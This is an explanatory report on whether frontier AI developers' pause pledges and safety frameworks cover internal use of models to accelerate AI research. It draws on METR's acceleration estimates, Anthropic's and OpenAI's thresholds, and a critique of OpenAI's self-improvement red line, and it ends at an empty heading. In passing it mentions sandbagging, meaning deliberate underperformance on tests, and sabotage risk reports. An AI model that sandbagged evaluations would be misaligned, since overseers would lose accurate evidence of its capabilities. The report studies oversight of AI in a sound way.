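# Do AI developers' pause pledges cover internal use of models for AI research?

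## What developers pledge and the stages at which a pledge can apply

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. In a framework, the developer describes abilities that would cause concern, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and promises safeguards for any model that has them. Many frameworks also contain a pause pledge, a statement that the company will stop or delay training, using or releasing a model under stated conditions. METR, an AI safety research nonprofit, compared twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

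A company's own staff are usually the first to use its new model, although "deployment" suggests a product launch. They have it write software, run experiments and produce training data for later models. This internal use matters for a pause because it is where AI would first speed up AI research. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally before anyone else has them, and to keep some internal for as long as they are in use.

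Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead include any model the developer uses for AI research, training data, evaluations or core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition is more useful for pause pledges because researchers keep using a model after its release to customers.

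### From pre-training to general release

Model development starts with pre-training, a long computation in which a neural network learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Next comes post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing software, and the training process strengthens whatever led to high scores.

Throughout training, engineers save checkpoints, which are working copies of the model at that point. Staff can use a checkpoint for internal work while the model is still training. Testers also examine successive checkpoints for dangerous abilities during training, often using a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The developer may then expand internal use, release the model to selected customers or partners, and release it to the public, though it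 can skip any of these steps.

Anthropic followed this order with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong abilities. For the first time, the company therefore held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before opening an early version to widespread internal use. Staff got the model on February 24. On April 7 Anthropic announced a limited release to partners who maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only, and decided against a general release. In June it released a newer model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology, and to a small number of trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted.

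Internal use of Mythos Preview began six weeks before its limited release. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the gap was six months, according to Stix and colleagues. A pledge that covered only release would not have applied during either gap.

### Three duties

A pause pledge can commit a company not to release a model, not to use it internally, or not to train it further. These commitments start to apply at different points and leave the company free to do different things.

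| Duty | Where it applies | What the company may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Not to release | Limited release, general release or both, depending on the wording | Train the model further and use it for any internal work |
| Not to use internally | From the first checkpoint that staff could put to work | Train the model further; use older models |
| Not to train further | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | Use the checkpoints it already has, including for research on other models |

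None of these duties implies another. During a halt to training, for example, staff can still use the last checkpoint to write code for a different model. Anthropic announced two steps in late November 2026 that apply to different stages, and neither is a promise about release. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that the company had delayed training by moving pre-training of its next model from November to January. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) covered a limit on internal use, a new 14-day wait before the company uses its most advanced models to improve future ones.

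Internal use is the hardest of the three stages to write a rule for. A ban on internal use has to allow at least testing, because testing a model requires running it. Reinforcement learning also involves running the model, so the rule has to specify whether it counts as training or use. METR's comparison has separate rows for halting deployment and halting development, but none for halting internal use. It lists Amazon, Naver and xAI only under deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only under development. Readers have to check each company's own definitions to see which category internal use falls under.

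### How a safety framework works, and where the model came from

A safety framework has four parts. A capability threshold describes an ability that would create serious risk. An evaluation tests whether a model has that ability or is close to it. Safeguards are the protections the developer promises for a model past the threshold. The last part, which includes any pause pledge, states what happens if the safeguards are not ready. Consequences can differ by threshold. In OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model at the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one at "Critical" needs them during development as well.

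The first published framework was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which built on ideas from the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, which later became METR. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the US biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.

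Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in technique. It aimed to design the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin is larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model should not be able to go from clearly safe to dangerous without being tested in between.

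If a test triggered and the security measures for the next level were ready, training could continue. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and study the result. If it was a false alarm, the company would improve the tests. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and consider deleting them. The company also pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

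This early text also covered internal use. Whether training could continue depended on security measures, while separate deployment measures governed the production of outputs from a level 3 model "externally or internally". The deployment measures included passing red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful help out of the model. For internal work, in which Anthropic counted reinforcement learning and other research, it promised to keep logs for at least 30 days and monitor them for harmful use or unexpected actions by the model. The 2023 policy therefore included all three duties in some form. Once a model had met the conditions, though, the measures did not limit how much staff could use it for AI research. In a companion summary, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic presented one such use as an advantage: during a pause, it could use the best models from the previous level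 to develop safety features for the next.

The British government took up the scheme a month later, ahead of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) set out optional practices and stated that they were not government policy. The document recommended thresholds, safeguards agreed in advance, and preparations to pause training runs or reduce access to deployed models. It also listed stages at which safeguards could apply: continued training, small-scale deployment such as internal use, large-scale deployment such as public release, the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible steps such as publishing the weights.

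The paper advised companies to deploy in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. Under this approach, internal use gives a company a chance to notice harm while it is still small. This is sound advice for preventing misuse by outsiders, because a company has far fewer employees than customers. It works less well for research acceleration, because a few researchers with a strong model are enough to cause it. The government did acknowledge that some models might need security measures "before even internal use", and it named harm during internal deployment as a risk of developing a model.

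In May 2024, sixteen companies made an international pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to assess risk before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, and four more companies joined later. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", so each company could decide for itself whether internal use counted as deployment.

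### How an unreleased model can help build the next one

Suppose a developer pledges not to release any model that crosses its threshold for cyberattack capability until strong safeguards against misuse are in place. In January, the developer finishes training Model A. Tests in February show that Model A has crossed the threshold, and the safeguards are not ready, so the developer withholds the model.

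In March, the company's researchers start using Model A to write training code for Model B, generate and filter B's training data, run small experiments to choose between designs, and monitor the main training run for faults. B is ready in August, earlier than it would have been without A. B crosses the same threshold, so the company also keeps it internal and uses it to work on Model C, without breaking its promise at any point in the year.

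Developers commonly use existing models for individual steps in building new ones. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on synthetic data from other models.

A duty not to use A internally would have stopped its work on B in March. A duty not to train A further would have had no effect, because A was already finished. Even a rule that any model must stop training at the threshold would have applied to B only after A had done most of its work on it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it".

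Withholding A still keeps a dangerous tool away from outside attackers, which was the purpose of the pledge. But such a promise may also be less of a sacrifice for a company than it appears. Stix and colleagues argue that competition could give developers their own reasons to keep their best models in-house, where rivals cannot use them and the models can take over the work of AI researchers, the company's scarcest labour.

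### What "bind" can mean

People who ask whether a voluntary pledge binds a company may be asking whether the pledge's wording commits the company, whether the company keeps the pledge, or whether anyone can enforce it. The answers can differ for the same pledge.

The Seoul promise not to "develop or deploy" covers internal use if "deploy" is read broadly, but may not if it is read narrowly. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release. A company that writes its own framework can choose the narrower sense. It may also be able to describe a system that does daily work for its staff as "research". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies this blurred boundary between research and deployment in existing rules.

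A pledge binds in practice if the company does what it promised when the condition arises, and showing this takes separate evidence. At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024, about six months later, that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. A company's restraint doesn't prove that its pledge works either. Anthropic said its decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it could have released the model without breaking that policy.

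A pledge is most binding when someone other than the company can enforce it. The Seoul commitments don't meet this standard because they are voluntary, and the signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they explained the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) and added that regulation would have to accompany them. California has since passed SB 53 (2025), which requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and separately to assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The duty to comply makes whatever the company wrote in its framework legally binding. If the company promised only not to release a dangerous model, its researchers can use that model to build the next one without breaching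 the framework.

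## How much AI research companies do with unreleased models

The more AI contributes to AI research, the larger the gap left by a pledge that ignores internal use. The most thorough outside evidence on this contribution is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of studying Anthropic's internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported the main result for the Associated Press: Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believe help from AI is much of the reason.

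### How METR arrived at a factor of two

METR used a capability index. The research organisation Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Its method, item response theory, uses the pattern of results to estimate how hard each test is and how able each model is, so models that took different tests can be compared on the same scale. Anthropic adapted the index for its own use, and METR calls this version AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the organisation, AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic.

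METR then compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, including several models that the public has never used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned but detailed summary, reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

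The interval applies to only one way of analysing the data. METR's other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because the index scored Anthropic's older models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges the figure to be "around twice", but would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

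Recent internal models raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models also rule out the argument, possible when only public models are charted, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous commenter who redrew METR's chart in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, is less sure, since a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. dprkay thinks the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

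METR is less certain how much of the speed-up is due to AI, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. Hiring may be one of them. dprkay points out that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mention it. Another favours a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. The pace of progress has also nearly doubled before, when AI did little of the work. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best public scores to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts at almost the same time, so its factor of two comes on top of that earlier acceleration.

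In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine METR's factor of two with its 80% share and conclude that AI alone has sped Anthropic up to about 1.7 times its historical pace. This is probably the better estimate of the effect of internal use, although it also includes the effect of released models that staff use.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure themselves. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. METR was able to publish a finding about AI's current limits. According to Bot Mutiny, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers described "signs of life".

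Anthropic had reached a similar estimate by August, but its public risk report that month described AI's effect on its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The small gap between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

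### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September the share was above 90%, according to a securities filing covered by Infobae (2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing puts the increase at more than 45 times for the third quarter. Anthropic warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

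In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so errors in how those models rate their own role could distort it.

In March 2026, when only staff could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with it compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate such gains. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked for basic details, including what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) similarly criticized a different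 staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing response in that survey as a negative one.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported the company's claim that its agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work on their own, now do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

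The follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish a research task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. The 46% applies to tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If they delegate harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate could stay flat while the agents do more of the research.

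OpenAI's staff use these agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Running a model costs OpenAI less than its list price, but these sums are still a sign that agents have become a large input to its research.

### Why the figures differ so much

Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code and leads about a quarter of its research, and the company is progressing roughly twice as fast as before. These figures are compatible because they measure different things.

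Claude's share of the code at Anthropic is measured in lines, including lines that nobody would have written otherwise. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors there, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. Without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so the fixes did not save four years of an engineer's time. They were useful, but they raised Claude's share of the code by much more than they sped up development of the next model.

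The work that AI leaves to people limits how much AI can speed up the whole job, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. The share of tasks AI does is therefore not a direct measure of the speedup. If AI takes over a fraction *p* of a job and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. With *p* at 26%, the job would go only 1.35 times as fast even if AI did its part instantly. With *p* at 90%, it would go at most ten times as fast.

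This explains why the remaining human work matters so much. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Anthropic's speed-up could still be 1.35 or higher, since people also use Claude for the work they lead themselves.

Choosing what to do next is another part of research where people still matter. Claude is very good at pursuing a goal that someone else has set. When asked to make a small model's training code run faster, Mythos Preview sped it up about 52 times, while a skilled human would need four to eight hours to speed it up four times. Anthropic also asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the human's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions won only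 about 20% of the time.

The speed of progress depends on computing power as well as all of this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In this model, a system's capability is the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in technique that get more out of the same compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate while overall progress doubles, all of the extra progress has to come from better technique.

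Suppose compute and technique each used to contribute one unit of growth per year. If compute still contributes one unit, technique must now contribute three to double the total from two to four, so it has to improve three times as fast. If technique had been contributing twice as much as compute, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

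Researchers also need compute for experiments, so speeding them up does not speed up discovery by the same amount. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which in the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard one in economics, means that discovery rises with the square root of each. With compute held constant, researchers must work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery, and nine times as fast to triple it. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last. Allowing for this, Cotra puts the gain in labour at roughly ten times.

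Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. This agreement is only modest support, because the reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys and the square-root rule is an assumption. If experiment compute matters more than labour, the gain in labour would have to be even larger. But the calculation shows how a company's researchers can work many times faster while its models improve only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly writes that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress behind its own measures of coding and experiments.

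### How far internal models are ahead of public ones

METR's chart, which dates each internal model by when most employees could use it, can also be used to estimate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton, who wants companies to use only released models for their own research, compared the best internal and public scores for each day from late February to late September 2026. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Claude Fable.

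The simplest way to interpret a point on the index is by how long Anthropic's models take to gain one, because a point does not stand for a fixed number of solved problems. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites Anthropic's estimate that its models' scores rose by 15.5 points per year before Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and by 28.8 points per year afterwards. Five points is about two months of progress at the newer rate and nearly four months at the older one. This conversion applies only to Anthropic's scores, which are not comparable with those in Epoch AI's public index.

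The public got its first Mythos-generation model more than three months after Anthropic's staff did. The staff's average lead was smaller, at two months of progress, because Anthropic released other models in the meantime that narrowed the gap.

The 5-point average could be too high, because Brinton's period begins just as staff received an unusually strong model, and a longer period might show a smaller typical lead. It could also be too low, because the people developing a model can use it before most of their colleagues, and METR's dates leave out that head start. According to dprkay, two unreleased models on the chart seem to be different checkpoints of models that Anthropic later released. Each differs from its public counterpart by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress, which hints at the size of the head start.

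Companies can also get more out of the same model than their customers can. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that AI companies run their models with vastly more compute than ordinary users do. A capability score does not measure that advantage.

The lead in points also depends on the pace of research. A two-month delay before release produced a lead of about 2.6 points at Anthropic's older rate and produces a lead of 4.8 at the newer one. If research keeps accelerating, the same delay will leave the public further behind.

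### Developers with less public data

OpenAI's November report includes its own version of the capability index, but no outside group has assessed research acceleration at OpenAI as METR did at Anthropic. For Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers, the public evidence on research acceleration comes mostly from the models they release.

METR's estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers is the closest to an industry-wide figure. It suggests that progress may have sped up across the field, but by less than at Anthropic. It can't show how much AI contributed at any one company, since a company might also have progressed faster by hiring more people or buying more chips.

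Public scores are also a poor guide to what a company has in-house. If a developer always releases its models three months after staff start using them, its public scores will rise at the same rate as its internal ones, and outsiders will see no sign of the delay. If the delay grows to six months, its public scores will rise more slowly than its internal ones. A developer that gave its best models only to its own researchers could therefore appear to be slowing down.

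## The capability thresholds that should set off a pause

Whether a speed-up of this size requires a company to stop anything depends on how its framework defines the AI research threshold, the point at which a model's help with AI research counts as dangerous. Some thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as replace a team of researchers, while others are based on how fast AI is progressing, which a company can judge only across several models.

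### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement as one of three areas of dangerous capability, along with biological and chemical threats and cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI treats reaching this threshold as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and requires tighter security.

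OpenAI's Critical threshold covers recursive self-improvement, which the company equates with fully automated AI research. A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is a model that causes a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

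These definitions date from April 2025, when OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical in any area. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. By then, OpenAI had determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Anthropic has reworded its threshold more than once. In March 2025 it set two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, instead described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or merely the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April, it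 clarified that it meant the rate of capability improvement.

The difference is large because, on Cotra's estimate, researchers have to work several times as fast before overall progress doubles. Under the productivity reading, Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in late 2025. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median self-reported gain of two times among heavy users, according to a thread quoted by the pseudonymous forum user wunan. The thread's author suspected the figure was inflated.

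Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4 and in force since July 8, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
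- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

A footnote explains that doubling the rate of exponential progress means making two normal years' gains in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold. A company that doubled its rate of progress would therefore make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. If compute still only tripled that year, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold.

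The baseline also changed, from the pace of progress in 2018 to 2024 in version 3.0 to the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help in version 3.4. The newer baseline is probably higher, because it can include the industry's 90% acceleration in 2024. Multiplying that acceleration by METR's 1.9 for Anthropic gives about 3.6 times the earlier pace. This figure is crude because the two estimates cover different models, but it shows how a company could be well past twice its old pace and still only be approaching the 2026 threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold first among the policy changes since its previous report.

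The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The acceleration level, like OpenAI's lagging indicator, can be reached only after progress has already sped up.

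### How much progress happens before a company meets the test

A test that looks backwards lets progress accumulate while the company waits for the result. OpenAI doesn't say how long "several months" is. If it means six, a company moving at five times the 2024 pace will make 30 months' worth of 2024-pace progress before a model meets the lagging indicator. In OpenAI's example, a step like the one from o1 to o3 takes four weeks, which adds up to six and a half such steps in half a year.

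This calculation assumes that the pace jumps overnight to five times the old pace. If the pace rose gradually, much more progress would happen before the test was met, because months at two, three or four times the old pace don't count towards it.

| How the pace changes | Months that pass | Months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles and stays there for a year | 12 | 24 |
| Jumps to five times and stays there for three months | 3 | 15 |
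| Jumps to five times and stays there for six months | 6 | 30 |
| Climbs steadily to five times over a year, then stays there for six months | 18 | 66 |

If Anthropic waited to observe a full year at double the pace, it would make 24 months of progress, which is not much less than 30. The difference would be larger afterwards if each company needed six months to agree on a response and build safeguards, and kept working in the meantime. The company at double the pace would make another 12 months of progress, and the one at five times the pace would make another 30.

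Measurement adds a further delay because benchmark scores describe finished models. By the time the scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already done. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that this is why the word "expect" matters in Anthropic's policy, since it lets the company declare the threshold met based on a forecast. OpenAI's lagging indicator does not allow this.

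### A critique of OpenAI's threshold

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* was posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It estimates that roughly three years' worth of progress, rounded up from 30 months, would occur before the lagging indicator applied. The post also dismisses the leading indicator because a model would have to be better at AI research than the best humans to meet it. Anthropic's experience supports this objection, because its progress has roughly doubled in speed with models that still need people to choose the research direction.

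Another complaint is that nobody could tell whether a model had met the test. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. The post cites Epoch AI's estimate of how long pre-training efficiency takes to double, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because even one of the best-measured trends is uncertain by a factor of three, according to the post, a fivefold acceleration over a few months might be impossible to distinguish from measurement error.

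That claim is somewhat too strong. METR's analyses of Anthropic gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, which differ by less than a factor of three, so a sustained fivefold jump would probably have stood out in the same data. But METR needed weeks of access to internal scores to produce those figures, and an outsider with only public releases would find such a jump much harder to detect.

OpenAI also judges the matter itself. According to the post, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. The model's system card listed no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

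The post also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, calling it a built-in escape hatch. The clause is narrower than that suggests, because OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. But OpenAI judges its own compliance with these conditions.

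As a replacement, the post proposes that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The post chose two months as roughly the time a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. It says the number is somewhat arbitrary and that committing in advance matters more. With time horizons doubling about every 3.5 months, the post predicted that the industry would have around two years to prepare.

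This rule would be clearer than OpenAI's, and it could apply before any acceleration shows up in the company's results. It still needs to define a month, because two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, while two calendar months are about 1,460. At the post's doubling rate, models would take about seven months to get from the lower figure to the higher one.

The measurement may also stop working at that length, which is a harder problem. Testers need tasks that would take people months, and a reliable estimate of how long each would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A time horizon also measures only one model's ability, not how much a company has sped up by running thousands of copies of it.

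In the discussion of the post, one reader argued for stopping right away. The reply was that an immediate pause would be ideal, but a future red line would be politically easier to accept.

### Saturated tests and a survey of 16 people

A company needs evidence that a model is below the threshold, but the usual tests are becoming less able to provide it. Once models get nearly everything right on a test, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a useful assistant from a replacement for the whole team. According to the thread that wunan quoted, all of Anthropic's AI research tests were close to saturation with Opus 4.5.

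In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold. This was a reasonable precaution, because the report would not depend on a judgment Anthropic no longer fully trusted.

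Anthropic's broader risk report that month still depended on the judgment that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic therefore argued that the risk of any of its models up to that level causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. Most of its autonomy tests were saturated, so it based the judgment mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

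METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the survey would have recorded a unanimous no even if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%.

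Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer from the rest, and Anthropic contacted them by direct message. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

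METR thought contacting only the people whose answers implied higher risk could bias the result, since employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. The survey's wording might also have encouraged people to answer no. The introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own experiments on developer productivity had also made it sceptical that people can judge AI's effect on their work, particularly with a model they have barely used.

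A better survey would not have solved another problem. Anthropic was testing for full automation, and METR pointed out that AI could dramatically accelerate research well before that. Progress could become much faster if AI wrote all the code and ran and analysed all the experiments while people only set the direction. Anthropic was also treating the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it.

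METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report's evidence alone. For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also suggested tracking measures that might change earlier, including algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

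The public record that reassured METR exists only for a released model. METR's official review, which ran from March 6 to April 27, excluded Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic's researchers were using throughout that time. Outsiders can't draw on months of public use to judge an unreleased model, so the company's own evidence has to be much better.

### Who makes the decision

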